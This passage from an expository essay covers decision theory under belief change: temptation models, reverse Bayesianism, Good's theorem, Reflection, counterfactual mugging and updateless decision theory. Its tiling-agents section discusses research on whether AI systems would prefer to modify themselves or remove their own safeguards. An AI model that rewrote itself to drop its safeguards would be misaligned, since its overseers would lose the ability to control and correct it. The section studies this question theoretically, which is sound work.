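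Epstein's example is an investor who may receive bad news about stocks. Her first choice is to commit today to holding a mixture of stocks and bonds if the news is bad. Her second is to choose between the mixture and bonds alone after hearing the news, and her last is to commit today to bonds alone. Since she ranks the mixture above bonds, she thinks today that the bad news would not justify selling all her stocks. Yet she would rather not have the option of selling them all, which suggests that she expects to overreact.

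Epstein, Noor and Sandroni (2008), in *Non-Bayesian updating*, extend the model to any number of periods. After a signal, the agent has a probability she considers correct, p, and another that tempts her, q. She acts on a compromise between them,

w × p + (1 − w) × q,

where w, which is above 0 and at most 1, measures how well she resists. Resisting also has a cost. If she chooses something other than what looks best by q, she loses (1 − w)/w times the difference in expected utility between the two options, calculated with q.

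Suppose that after "dry" the correct probability of rain is 0.2 and the tempting one is 0.8. With w = 0.5 the organiser acts on 0.5, which is the worried organiser's belief, and moves indoors. With w = 0.8 she acts on 0.32, just below her threshold of 0.35, and correctly stays outdoors. But if she uses the tempting probability, outdoors is worth −6 and the hall 3, so resisting temptation has a disutility of 0.25 × 9 = 2.25. She expects this disutility with probability 0.5, so today she would give up as much as 1.125 to have no choice after "dry". Strotz's sophisticated planner would give up nothing, because she foresees making the right choice anyway.

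In this model, an agent wants commitment if and only if she doesn't update by Bayes' rule, because the model excludes other sources of temptation. Otherwise, the investor might avoid stocks after bad news because she has become more averse to risk, even if her beliefs are Bayesian. Epstein excludes this with an axiom about gambles unrelated to the news, such as a bet on a roulette wheel. Such a gamble must be worth the same amount to her after bad news as after good news.

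The inference also requires the agent to know her own weakness. An investor who will panic but doesn't expect to sees no reason to pay for commitment, so the test would wrongly classify her as a Bayesian. Epstein knows of no definitive evidence on how self-aware people are, and treats full self-awareness as a plausible working hypothesis.

The model covers many kinds of error. If an agent gives too much weight to her earlier opinion, for instance, her new probability might be

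(1 − k) × (the conditionalized probability) + k × (the old probability).

With k = 0.5, the organiser's probability would move from 0.4 to only 0.5 after "wet" and only 0.3 after "dry". In related work, Epstein and his co-authors found that agents who underreact in this way still learn the truth in the long run with probability 1, but agents who overreact may become certain of something false.

### Ranking one's possible points of view

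Epstein thinks there are no objectively correct beliefs, so he doesn't call it irrational for an agent to change her view of the world after a signal. But his agent still judges her later choices by her current beliefs. Spohn's theory is about when an agent should judge them this way.

Spohn argues that an agent must predict her later choice from the beliefs and desires she will have when she makes it, but should judge how good that choice is from the best point of view available to her. In his example, he is going to a dinner party where he will drink. Taking a cab both ways has a utility of −40. If he drives there, then at the end of the evening he will value going home by cab at −30 and driving home at −5, so he will drive. He should judge that choice by his sober utility for driving home drunk, which is −50. This is worse than −40, so he should take a cab both ways.

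The worried organiser should do the same. If she judged by tomorrow's worried probabilities, a contract to go outdoors after "dry" would give her 3 after "wet" and 0 after "dry", an average of 1.5. She gets 3 without the contract, so she would think it harmful.

Today's beliefs are not always the right standard, though. After "dry", the organiser will know something she doesn't know now. Spohn therefore has the agent use the "positive counterpart" of her later state, which is the state she would have reached if she had changed only for the better. In the organiser's counterpart after "dry", she has heard the forecast but has not started to worry, so she gives rain a probability of 0.2. If the agent could have made an observation but didn't, the counterpart is an average over what she might have seen.

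Spohn applies this to desires as well as beliefs. For example, he hated beer until he was 35 and then learned to like it. An agent may regard a change of taste as an improvement, as education often is, or as a decline, as with many addictions. She may also think that her old and new desires can't be ranked, in which case she should judge her later choices by her later desires. Spohn suggests that a sober-minded person sees most of the changes that come with age in this third way. He reads Strotz's method as meant for agents who think every coming change is for the worse.

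On Spohn's view, superiority doesn't come in degrees, so an agent judging a choice can never trade a little of it for some other benefit. This seems too strict for someone who can't tell whether tomorrow's worry will reflect a mood or an insight, because she would want to give her later opinion partial weight.

### Possibilities the agent has not thought of

All these planners can describe the change they expect, which nobody can do with a concept they don't yet have.

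Suppose the organiser, who gives rain a probability of 0.4 and dry weather 0.6, hears that smoke from a distant wildfire might reach the town, a possibility she had never considered. Under Karni and Vierø's rule, which they call reverse Bayesianism, she keeps the old ratio of rain to dry weather. If she gives smoke 0.1, the probability of rain drops to 0.36 and that of dry weather without smoke to 0.54, which is still a ratio of 2 to 3. The rule doesn't determine what probability she should give smoke. It is "reverse" because it runs an ordinary update backwards. If she later learns that there will be no smoke, she divides both probabilities by 0.9 and returns to 0.4 and 0.6.

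Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, derive the rule from preferences, much as economists derive conditionalization from dynamic consistency. Suppose one ticket pays $3 if it rains and another pays $2 if the weather is dry and free of smoke. Before the organiser hears about the fire, she values each at $1.20. Neither ticket pays if there is smoke, so it seems hearing about the fire should not make her prefer one to the other. If she remains indifferent, three times her new probability for rain must equal twice her new probability for dry, smoke-free weather, so the ratio of the two probabilities stays at 2 to 3.

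The argument fails if the new possibility changes how likely the old ones are relative to each other. Steele and Stefánsson's *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness* gives the example of a man who sees his partner enter his best friend's house on an evening when she had said she would be working late. He concludes that they are having an affair and are not just good friends. Then someone suggests that they might be planning a surprise party for him, which he had not thought of. This new possibility makes an affair less likely relative to friendship.

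Suppose, with invented numbers, that he first gave an affair a probability of 0.1 and friendship 0.9, and thought a secret visit had a probability of 0.5 given an affair and 0.01 given friendship. After he sees the visit, his probability for an affair rises to 0.05/0.059, or about 0.85. When he thinks of the party, he realises that the probability of a secret visit given friendship is more like 0.05. The same visit now supports an affair less strongly, and his probability for it falls to 0.05/0.095, or about 0.53.

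In another of their examples, someone wonders whether a cinema is showing a thriller or a comedy, and whether it is in French or German. She then realises that the difficulty of the language also matters to her. She thinks the cinema's owner would choose a film with simple language, and she associates simple language with thrillers, so a thriller becomes more likely relative to a comedy. The new distinction lets her use knowledge she already had. Steele and Stefánsson defend a more restricted principle instead. Keeping the ratio does seem right in the smoke example, as long as the fire is irrelevant to whether it will rain.

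Mahtani's counterexample shows a logical problem with keeping the ratios between your old probabilities when a new possibility occurs to you. You are staying in a flat that Bob, a tenant, shares with his landlord. You hear someone singing in the shower and assign a probability of 0.5 to each of them being the singer. Since Bob is the only tenant you know of, you also assign 0.5 to "the singer is a tenant". Then it occurs to you that there may be another tenant. If you keep both the ratio of "landlord" to "Bob" and the ratio of "landlord" to "a tenant", then "Bob" and "a tenant" must still be equally likely, so the probability that the singer is another tenant must be zero.

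Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, responds that an agent facing a new possibility should first revise its picture of what the possibilities are, and only then extend its probabilities to the new picture. In the flat example, you would first recognise that "a tenant" now covers more than just Bob, so you should not expect the ratio of its probability to that of "landlord" to stay the same.

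Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) relax reverse Bayesianism by allowing a discovery to rule out some old possibilities as well as add new ones. Schipper (2025) relaxes it differently, showing that an agent with even slight doubts about its prior may appear to break the rule. The agent has other priors in reserve, as in Ortoleva's model, and updates them all by reverse Bayesianism, but the discovery may change which one it trusts most.

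### Planning for surprise

An agent can prepare for discoveries by reserving some probability for "something else". Karni and Vierø (2016) model a decision maker who assigns a probability to discovering unknown consequences and a utility to those consequences, although the decision maker can't yet describe them and they may not exist.

This can be enough to make a decision. Suppose the worried organiser is considering the contract to go outdoors after "dry", and thinks that after this forecast there is a 0.1 probability of something other than rain or dry weather. Rain and dry weather keep their ratio, with probabilities of 0.18 and 0.72. Let u be the value of a surprise if the contract forces her outdoors, and v its value if she remains free and moves indoors, as she expects to. After "dry", the contract is then worth 7.2 − 1.8 + 0.1 × u, and remaining free is worth 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × v. The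 contract is better unless v exceeds u by more than 27. The best and worst outcomes she has thought of differ by only 20, so she can sign without knowing what the surprise might be, provided she doesn't expect a disaster far worse than any outcome she has considered.

A catch-all also lets an agent treat some discoveries as ordinary refinements. When the organiser hears about the smoke, she can take its probability out of "something else" and leave the probabilities of rain and dry weather unchanged. But she can't say how likely a "dry" forecast is given "something else", because that depends on what the something is. She simply had to choose the 0.1 in the calculation above. Even with a catch-all, a discovery can change what her old evidence supports, as the surprise party did.

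Hammond (2026), in *Bounded Rationality with Subjective Evaluations in Enlivened but Truncated Decision Trees*, doubts that an agent can list in advance even the general form of what it might discover. He retells the story of Ulysses as four decision trees. In the first, naive sailors see a short route past the sirens' island and a long one around it. In the second, a sophisticated sailor knows that the song is deadly and takes the long route. In the third, the sorceress Circe has told Ulysses that wax in the crew's ears would make the short route safe, and in the fourth, that he can listen to the song if they tie him to the mast. Ulysses gets a larger tree at each stage, rather than learning which of his existing possibilities is true.

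Sophisticated planning can therefore go wrong even if every prediction about oneself is correct. The sailor who takes the long route reasons correctly from the options in his decision tree, but the tree omits the option of having himself tied to the mast. Hammond advises adding detail to the tree before each choice, choosing the best option in it, and then repeating the process with whatever part of the tree remains. The agent assigns values to whatever lies beyond the tree, much as a chess program scores positions without playing the game out.

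## When to leave a decision to one's later self

Hammond's planner makes most choices later, with a more detailed tree and more evidence. The calm organiser does the same when she waits for the forecast, but the worried organiser gains nothing by waiting. In 1967 I. J. Good proved that waiting for free information never lowers the expected utility of an agent like the calm organiser. His proof depends on what the agent believes about its later self.

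### Why free information is worth having

Suppose an agent can choose an act now, or first learn which of E₁, E₂ and so on is true and then choose from the same acts. Today's expected utility of an act A is an average over what the agent might learn:

EU(A) = the sum of P(Eᵢ) × EU(A given Eᵢ).

If the agent chooses now, it has to use one act for every case, so it gets the largest of these sums. If it waits, it can use the best act for each case, and its expected utility today is

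the sum of P(Eᵢ) × (the largest EU(A given Eᵢ) of any act A).

The agent could instead fix on a single act today. The best act in each case is at least as good there as the fixed one, so every term in the sum for waiting is at least as large as the matching term for the fixed act. The total for waiting is therefore at least as large too. Waiting is strictly better unless one act is best whatever the agent learns.

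If the organiser decides now, her best choice is to book the hall, which is worth 3 in both cases. If she waits, she still gets 3 after "wet" but 6 after "dry", so waiting is worth 4.5.

A graph of the value of the organiser's best act against her probability for rain shows the same result. The value is 3 when the probability is above 0.35. Below that, it rises as rain becomes less likely, reaching 10 when she is sure of dry weather. The graph never bulges upwards, so spreading her probability from 0.4 out to 0.6 and 0.2 can only raise the average value. Ramsey drew such a graph in a note from the 1920s, published as *Weight or the Value of Knowledge* (1990). Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds another forerunner of Good's argument in a 1931 paper by Hosiasson.

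### What the proof takes for granted

In *The Value of Knowledge*, Skyrms lists the proof's hidden assumptions, including that learning doesn't change the options. He illustrates this one with a film in which Costello has to keep a match dry until a crucial moment. Costello lights the match early to check that it is dry, so he can't use it when the moment comes.

The agent must also be certain that it will conditionalize and then choose the best act. Neth stresses in *Rational Aversion to Information* that actually doing so is not enough. In one of his examples, Ann can watch one toss of a coin of unknown bias before deciding whether to bet on the next. Her present probability for a second head, conditional on a first, is 2/3. Given a first head, a small bet on heads that wins or loses $1 is therefore worth about $0.33, and a large one that wins $2 or loses $10 is worth −$2.

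Suppose Ann thinks she may overreact to a head and become 95% sure of another, and likewise for tails. (Neth makes her 90% sure, which leaves the two bets exactly tied.) The large bet will then look better to her than the small one. If she gives overreacting a probability of e, watching the toss is worth

(1 − e) × 1/3 − e × 2,

which is negative when e is above 1/7. Any bet she makes now is worth at most zero and she can decline to bet, so above that level she should refuse to watch. This holds even if she would in fact have conditionalized perfectly.

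Neth thinks the same reasoning explains why people grade essays without seeing the students' names, or avoid checking their investments every day. This reasoning also weakens Al-Najjar and Weinstein's argument against Ellsberg's choices. They treated paying to avoid information as absurd, yet an expected utility maximiser with a single probability for each event should sometimes do it. Still, Ann avoids information only when she expects to handle it badly, while agents with imprecise beliefs may avoid it without expecting any mistake. *Can free evidence be bad?* confirms that Good's theorem fails for such agents under several plausible decision theories.

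### From the value of information to Reflection

Good's result doesn't require the agent to learn a proposition for certain. In *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, Graves extended it to agents who use Jeffrey's rule. Skyrms then dropped the rule and assumed only the conditional form of Reflection, applied to all of the agent's later probabilities together. By Reflection, if the agent supposes that it will have a particular set of probabilities tomorrow, it has those same probabilities today on that supposition. It therefore already rates the choice it would make tomorrow, on that supposition, at least as highly as any act it could fix on now. Averaging over the sets of probabilities it might have gives Good's result, regardless of where the new beliefs come from.

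Huttegger's *Reflection* argues in the opposite direction, starting from the requirement that the agent never expect learning to make its decisions worse. As a rough example, suppose the agent will know its own probabilities tomorrow, and that its current probability of rain is y, conditional on its probability tomorrow being x. If x and y differ, we can set a price between x and y dollars for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, and let the sale count only if tomorrow's probability is x.

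If x is the higher number, the agent will buy a ticket tomorrow that it thinks overpriced today. If x is lower, it will turn down a ticket it would like to buy today. In both cases, it would do better to decide now. For example, the worried organiser will pay $0.75 after "wet" for a ticket that she values today at $0.60 given "wet". She gives "wet" a probability of 0.5, so leaving this choice to her later self costs her $0.075 on average.

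The derivation works only if the demand holds for every possible decision, and an agent usually faces only one. The organiser who will move to 0.7 or 0.1 violates Reflection, but each number is on the correct side of her 0.35 threshold, so she still gets the full 4.5 from waiting. The organiser with a 0.2 chance of losing her calm gets 4.2, which also beats booking the hall now. Violating Reflection therefore means that some decision would go wrong, and the agent has to check whether it is the one she faces.

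### Total trust

Reflection is also too strong when the later self may be unsure of its own probabilities. Suppose you think it equally likely that a coin landed heads or tails. An expert gives heads a probability of 0.9 if it landed heads and 0.2 if it landed tails. Since she isn't sure how the coin landed, she isn't sure what her own probability is. If you learn that it is 0.9, you can infer that the coin landed heads, so you should give heads a probability of 1 rather than 0.9. You also violate the expectation form, since your expectation of her probability is 0.55 and your own probability is 0.5. Yet her probability is closer to the truth than yours however the coin landed, so you should be glad to let her decide for you.

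Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021), in *Deference Done Better*, propose to define deference by such decisions. You defer to an expert if, for every decision, you expect her choice to be at least as good as any option you could pick yourself. The expert may be your own later self. They prove that this is equivalent to a condition they call total trust:

E_now(X given that E_later(X) is at least t) ≥ t, for every quantity X and every number t.

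Here E_now(X) is your present estimate of X and E_later(X) is the expert's. X can be any quantity that depends on how things turn out, such as the utility of an act. If you learn that the expert's estimate is at least 5, your own estimate should be at least 5. In the coin example, if you learn that she gives heads a probability of at least 0.9, your own probability becomes 1, which the condition allows.

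To prove one direction, suppose the condition fails, so that your estimate of X is below t even given that the expert's is at least t. If she is offered a choice between X and a fixed amount just below t, she will take X whenever her estimate reaches t. Given that it has, you would rather have the fixed amount, so you prefer to choose that amount yourself.

To prove the other direction, consider a choice between two acts, A and B. The expert picks A only if she estimates that its advantage over B is at least zero. If you totally trust her, you estimate the same on learning that she does, so her choice is at least as good by your standards as always taking B. Swapping the acts shows that it is also at least as good as always taking A. The proof is harder with more than two acts.

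A similar condition for probabilities alone is too weak. Dorst had conjectured that trusting an expert's probabilities in this one-sided way, including her conditional ones, would be enough to justify letting her choose for you. Dorst and colleagues found a counterexample with three possibilities, to which you assign probabilities of 0.17, 0.56 and 0.27. You trust the expert's probabilities in this way, but you shouldn't let her decide whether to take a gamble that pays 29, −3 or −13 respectively. She will accept it whichever of her three possible opinions she turns out to have, and you expect it to lose 0.26.

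Total trust explains why Zollman and Dorst's non-introspective agent had no reason to fear her later choices, although her expected probability for heads rose from 0.5 to 0.75. If an agent is certain that it will know its own later probabilities, and it trusts its later self on every question, total trust and Reflection are equivalent. If the trust covers only one question, an agent can again satisfy total trust while violating Reflection. An organiser who underreacts, moving only to 0.5 after "wet" and 0.3 after "dry", violates Reflection. But her probability moves in the right direction and never too far, so she satisfies total trust for any decision whose result depends only on the weather. An organiser who moves to 0.7 after "wet" doesn't, because she would then pay $0.65 for a ticket that she now thinks would be worth $0.60 in that case.

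### Counterfactual mugging

A predictor can make information harmful to an agent even when nothing is wrong with the agent's beliefs. Skyrms uses Newcomb's problem to show this for evidential decision theory. A psychologist has put $1,000,000 in an opaque box if her test predicted that you would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that you would also take a visible $1,000. Evidential decision theorists treat their own choice as evidence about what is in the box, so they take only the box. If she offers to let them look inside first, they should decline, because after looking they would take the extra $1,000 whatever they saw, and that is evidence that the box is empty. Causal decision theorists, who consider only what their choice causes, take the extra $1,000 whether or not they look, so they lose nothing by looking.

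Counterfactual mugging, which Nesov (2009) introduced in *Counterfactual Mugging*, is a problem for both schools. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, give a version with smaller sums. Omega, an honest and perfect predictor, tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks you for $10. If it lands tails, Omega works out what you would have done after heads, and gives you $100 if you would have paid. Before the toss, being someone who would pay is worth

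0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $10 = $45,

and being someone who would refuse is worth nothing. Once the coin has landed heads, paying just loses $10.

Before the toss, an agent that expects to refuse would spend up to $45 to bind itself to pay, or to make the decision without hearing how the coin landed. Yet it will conditionalize correctly, and it satisfies Reflection. It also doesn't violate dynamic consistency as economists define it. That condition compares only plans that have the same result if the evidence is false, and here paying and refusing have different results after tails.

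Good assumes that each term in his sum depends only on what the agent does after one piece of evidence. This assumption fails in counterfactual mugging, where the agent's choice after heads also determines what happens after tails. An agent that obeys consequentialism ignores the tails branch once it knows that the coin landed heads, so it leaves out most of the value of its disposition.

### Choosing by the prior

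In 2009 Wei Dai proposed updateless decision theory, under which an agent never replaces its original probabilities when it decides what to do. It still notices what it observes, but it asks which response to that observation was best according to its prior. In the version now called UDT 1.0, after observing o the agent chooses the act a that maximises

E(utility given that I respond to o with a),

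where E is the expectation under the prior. After heads, paying has a value of $45 by this standard, so the agent pays.

An agent using UDT 1.0 can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose someone asks you twice to press a red or a green button, erasing your memory of the first press but telling you which round you are in. Pressing green both times earns $10, pressing red both times earns $5, and pressing one of each earns nothing. If in each round you think you will press red in the other with a probability above 2/3, red looks better both times, so you could end up with $5. Dai's later version, UDT 1.1, avoids this by having the agent choose a whole policy at once, the policy π that maximises E(utility given that my policy is π). Here that means pressing green in both rounds.

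In ordinary decisions, an updateless agent behaves like one that conditionalizes. Under UDT 1.1, the organiser would follow "outdoors only after 'dry'", the plan worth 4.5. Her choice after "dry" affects only the cases where the forecast is "dry", so the best response by her prior is also the best by her updated probabilities. The two methods can differ only if her response to one observation affects what happens after another, or affects how likely the observations are. Unlike a resolute planner, an updateless agent follows the best plan even if it never made a plan.

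A variation by Demski and colleagues shows that evidence matters to an updateless agent to the same extent that it matters to Omega. Omega's coin has an unknown bias, with every bias equally likely, and you see some trial tosses first. If Omega considers only what you would do after the tosses you actually saw, you should use them to estimate the bias and pay unless the probability of heads is above 10/11. If Omega instead averages over everything you might have seen, you should pay regardless of what the trial tosses show.

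### Should one pay after seeing heads?

A commenter on *Counterfactual Mugging* gives the usual reason for paying. Before you know how the coin landed, you want to be the sort of person who pays, and you aren't that sort of person if you refuse when asked. Another commenter compares Omega with a neighbour who buys a lottery ticket for you while you are out. The ticket was well worth its price, but it lost, and most people would think they owed him the money. Others reply that you will go on dealing with a neighbour but will never see Omega again.

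The argument for paying is stronger in a symmetric version. Omega asks you for $10 however the coin lands, and gives you $100 if you would have paid had it landed the other way. People who pay are certain to end up $90 richer, while people who refuse get nothing. Someone who refuses can still say that by the time Omega asks, whether they get the $100 is already settled, so paying can only leave them poorer.

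In the original case, the reason to refuse is that you know the coin landed heads, and no one will ever receive the $100. Higher stakes make that reason harder to dismiss. One commenter imagines a version in which Omega would have revealed something of enormous value after tails, but asks you to murder 15 people now that the coin has landed heads.

Another objection is that what an updateless agent should do depends on how likely it originally thought it was to meet beings it will never meet. Suppose a being called No-mega might also exist, who gives $100 to anyone who would have refused Omega. If you will meet No-mega with probability p and Omega otherwise, a policy of paying is worth 45 × (1 − p) dollars and a policy of refusing is worth 100 × p. Paying is better only if p is below 9/29, or about 0.31. An agent that updates can ignore No-mega once Omega has appeared, but an updateless agent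 still has to decide using its original value of p.

The argument about what sort of person to be shows that, if you hear about the game before the toss, you should bind yourself to pay. It shows that paying is rational for someone who never had that chance only if an act is rational whenever it comes from the best disposition to have. Kavka's toxin puzzle raises doubts about that premise. The case for paying is much stronger for someone designing an agent before the toss, and an agent that can rewrite its own program is in that position with respect to its later self.

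### Agents with no wish to change themselves

The worried organiser would like to change the person she will be tomorrow, and so would a conditionalizing agent that foresees counterfactual mugging. Demski and colleagues ask which agents have no such wish. By their definition, an agent trusts a later self if it wouldn't prefer to modify that self, given the chance. A set of properties "tiles" if agents with those properties trust their successors to keep them, so that the properties repeat through time like floor tiles. They are mainly interested in AI systems that might remove their own safeguards, but the definition applies to any agent.

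Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied the problem in 2013 for agents that take an action only if they can prove in some formal system T that it is safe. Suppose such an agent wants to build a successor that works the same way. It can't list everything the successor will do, so it needs to prove in general that if T proves an action is safe, then the action is safe.

Löb's theorem prevents a sound agent from proving that it can trust a successor that uses the same proof system, T. If T can prove "if T proves A, then A", then T can already prove A. An agent that proved this conditional for every A could therefore prove that every action is safe, including disastrous ones. A sound agent can approve successors that use a weaker proof system than its own, but those successors would then have to build still weaker ones. The LessWrong forum entry *tiling agents* calls this inability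 to establish trust the Löbian obstacle.

Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning, but he gave no positive result about agents that preserve themselves. Demski and colleagues aim to give one for updateless agents, and describe their theorems as mathematical sketches.

Their theorem for UDT 1.1 has one main assumption, policy fairness, which requires that two policies with the same outward behaviour have the same expected utility. This rules out a world that rewards agents for being written in one programming language or for rewiring themselves. Any policy that includes self-modification can be replaced with one that looks the same from outside, in which the agent does what the modification would have forced it to do but doesn't modify itself. If the organiser's policy is to rewire herself today so that she goes outdoors after "dry",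 the replacement is to pretend to rewire herself and still go outdoors after "dry". Under policy fairness, both policies have the same expected utility.

The theorem follows because every self-modifying policy has an equally good replacement without self-modification, so UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers to modify itself. Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying because UDT 1.1 chooses its whole policy in a single calculation and never has to trust its later decisions. No powerful agent could work that way, since it would have to plan its response to everything it might ever observe.

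Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had set a stricter requirement, the Vingean principle, under which a theorem of this kind must allow for an agent that can't predict what its successor will do. The agent must base its trust on general knowledge of how the successor chooses, much as you can expect a chess champion to beat you without knowing which moves she will make.

UDT 1.0 fits the principle better because it considers one response at a time and may be unsure of the others. The theorem for UDT 1.0 still assumes policy fairness and adds an assumption called policy coordination. Under this assumption, if some policy is at least as good overall as the agent's actual one, then each of that policy's responses, considered separately, must look at least as good as the agent's actual response. The two-button example violates this assumption. Pressing green twice is the better policy, but green looks worse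 in each round to an agent that expects to press red in the other, so such an agent would have a reason to rewire itself.

1. Suppose that, after some observation, UDT 1.0 strictly prefers a self-modifying act to every ordinary one. The act is then part of its actual policy.
2. By policy fairness, the replacement policy without self-modification is just as good overall.
3. By policy coordination, the replacement's response to that observation looks at least as good as the self-modifying act.
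4. That response is an ordinary act, which contradicts the supposition.

Demski and colleagues criticise this result as well. They argue that the agent's trust comes from a "bold and unjustifiable assumption that it believes its own decisions are good", not from its way of making decisions.

They also prove a third theorem, in which the agent knows only that its later acts will come from the UDT 1.0 rule, not which acts they will be. This theorem needs more assumptions. Each self-modification may change only one response and may not trigger further modifications. Before the agent knows what its later best choice is, it must also value that choice at least as highly as it would if it knew. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it, and concede that this last assumption almost violates the Vingean principle. An unsigned follow-up, *Tiling Without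 Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, lets these estimates be wrong as long as the average error shrinks to zero with experience, but it needs further assumptions about how the agent's choices relate to one another or about how much the agent explores.

These theorems cover only changes that the agent chooses. An updateless agent may not want to modify itself, but a drug or a bad mood could still impair its judgment. Stability also doesn't make an agent sensible, because an agent with an unreasonable prior will be content to keep acting on it.

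A poor prior is a serious problem for any agent that has to work things out by calculation. A logical inductor's early beliefs can be absurd, and an agent that consulted only those beliefs would also ignore most of what it later worked out. Demski and colleagues want an updateless agent to treat the results of its own thinking as it treats the trial tosses of Omega's coin, acting as if it had updated whenever that is to its advantage. To do this, the agent has to assign probabilities to the belief states that further thought might produce, but a full description of such a state is much longer than any sentence the agent currently has a probability for. Sam Eisenstat has modified logical induction to get around this problem. It is still a conjecture that some version of UDT 1.0 built on his method would tile.

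## Predicting one's own choice while making it

An updateless agent compares its options by the utility it expects given that it chooses each one. The usual formula for a probability conditional on an option requires a probability for the option itself, so the agent would need to estimate how likely it is to choose each option while it is still deciding. Suppose the organiser must decide today, without a forecast, between the hall, worth 3, and an outdoor event, worth 2. While she compares them, can she also think it 70% likely that she will book the hall?

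The philosopher Isaac Levi thought not, and his slogan was that deliberation crowds out prediction. Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, distinguishes two versions of the thesis:

- **Weak thesis:** an agent doesn't give probability 0 or 1 to any of the options it is choosing among.
- **Strong thesis:** the agent gives those options no probabilities at all.

In *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, Levi (2007) accepts both with small refinements. For example, the organiser may be certain that she will choose one of the two venues, as long as she regards each as a serious possibility.

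Neither thesis rules out probabilities conditional on an option. Ramsey already held that someone can have a degree of belief in q given p without having one in p. But the strong thesis does rule out probabilities for anything that depends on the choice. Suppose the organiser thinks the neighbours will complain with probability 0.8 if she goes outdoors and 0.3 if she books the hall. For any option A and any event E that depends on it,

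P(A) = [P(E) − P(E given not-A)] / [P(E given A) − P(E given not-A)].

If she assigns a probability of 0.5 to a complaint, her probability of going outdoors must be 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. So if she cannot assign a probability to going outdoors, she cannot assign one to a complaint either.

### Bets on one's own choice

Spohn defended the strong thesis in 1977 with an argument about bets. An agent that gives an event a probability of 2/3 should pay up to two thirds of the prize for a ticket on it, however large the prize. Suppose the organiser can buy a ticket that pays out if she chooses to go outdoors. If it costs 4 and pays 6, in units of utility, she should buy it and go outdoors, because the net gain of 2 raises the value of going outdoors to 4. If it costs 0.4 and pays 0.6, the gain of 0.2 is too small to change her choice, so she should refuse the ticket and book the hall. The price is two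 thirds of the prize in both cases, but her willingness to bet depends on the size of the gain, so the ratio can't measure how likely she thinks she is to go outdoors.

Rabinowicz replies that this assumes she is certain that she will go outdoors once she has bought the ticket, but betting on an act is not the same as deciding to perform it. She could be certain only if she were certain that she would choose rationally. In that case she would also be certain, before anyone offered a bet, that she would book the hall, and the weak thesis rules out that certainty.

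The argument doesn't require certainty. If the offer merely makes her think she is more likely to go outdoors, her response to it doesn't reveal what she thought before. But Rabinowicz points out that this version would also rule out predictions of later choices, which Levi himself allows. A ticket on next month's venue would also give her a motive, so she could have no probability for next month's choice either. We could keep those predictions by supposing that she forgets the ticket as soon as she buys it. That doesn't help with today's choice, because she has no time to forget if she decides on the ticket and the venue together.

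Rabinowicz therefore accepts that agents have no betting rates for their present options, but he thinks they still have probabilities for them. The philosopher James Joyce also thinks that these probabilities exist and are only hard to measure. Rabinowicz describes a bet that would measure them in principle. The organiser agrees to trade a ticket that pays 1 if she goes outdoors, at a price c, without knowing whether she will have to buy it or sell it. If her probability of going outdoors is p, buying is worth p − c and selling is worth c − p. One of these is negative unless c equals p, so someone who judges by the worst case agrees only at that price. Since she doesn't know whether she will buy or sell, the deal gives her no motive to choose either venue. Rabinowicz concedes that such ignorance is very rare, and that other rules for choosing under ignorance would give a different result.

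He seems right that the betting argument doesn't establish the strong thesis. Being offered a bet can change our probabilities for ordinary events too, as when a stranger's eagerness to bet suggests inside information, but nobody concludes that we have no probabilities for those events.

### Options one is certain not to take

Levi's own argument also uses a bet, but its conclusion is about which options are open to an agent:

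1. Someone offers the organiser a ticket that pays 1 if she books the hall. She can combine either venue with buying or refusing the ticket.
2. If she books the hall she is sure to win, so she should be willing to pay any price up to 1.
3. Her betting rate for the hall is therefore 1. If betting rates are probabilities, she is certain that she will book it.
4. By the weak thesis, an option that she is certain not to take is not open to her, so she never had the option of going outdoors.

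The same reasoning applies to every decision, so only the best options would ever be open, and a rule to choose the best would never exclude an open option. Levi wants rules of choice that sometimes do, so he rejects the assumption that agents have probabilities for their options. He doesn't say that such probabilities are contradictory.

Rabinowicz objects that the organiser's willingness to buy the ticket together with booking the hall doesn't mean she would buy it on its own. A driver behind a slow vehicle may be willing to change lanes and accelerate, but not to accelerate without changing lanes. Levi answers that a deliberating agent controls the whole combination and so has no reason to doubt that it will carry out both parts. If it considers the ticket on its own, it is no longer deliberating about the venue.

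This answer is fair, but it weakens step 3. If the organiser can make the ticket pay by booking the hall, the price she accepts reflects her control over the result, not how likely she thought it was. Liu and Price (2019), in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, make a similar point about Ramsey's theory, which defines probabilities by an agent's choices among gambles. A gamble on one's present choice just adds a prize to one of the options. They conclude that the strong thesis is true in Ramsey's theory, but that one can easily extend the theory to make the thesis false.

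The weak thesis is attractive even without bets, since it seems pointless to deliberate about something you already regard as settled. But Gaifman (1999), in *Self-reference and the acyclicity of rational choice*, describes an apparent counterexample. A man calculates reliably but slowly, and a quicker friend who knows his aims tells him what he will choose. He believes her and does it. Gaifman, who supports the thesis, says that the man had already chosen to do whatever the calculation favoured, and that his friend only finished the calculation. This reply saves the thesis, but it implies that an agent that always maximises expected utility has made all its choices in advance and has only calculations left to do.

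### What the probabilities could be for

Spohn also argues, more simply, that the probabilities an agent assigns to her own options play no part in choosing between them. The outdoor option is worth 2 to the organiser however likely she is to choose it. She will choose the act she likes best, "be its probability as it may".

Rabinowicz answers that a probability for one's own choice can be useless without being harmful. If the agent gave the hall a probability of 0.7 last night on good evidence, starting to deliberate gives her no evidence against that figure. The figure might even help, since she need not spend much time on an unattractive option that she is unlikely to choose. Such probabilities can also explain why some deliberations never settle. If you are hiding from a pursuer who predicts you well, leaning towards one hiding place makes it look more dangerous. Spohn replied to these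 last two points that decision theory is not a theory of the process of deliberation.

Joyce agrees with Spohn that the probability of an act is never a reason for or against it, but he thinks that changes in such probabilities are part of how people decide. As the hall comes to look better, the organiser becomes more confident that she will decide on it, and once she is certain, she has decided. Believing something because one likes it is ordinarily wishful thinking, but Joyce thinks this case is different because the belief is self-fulfilling.

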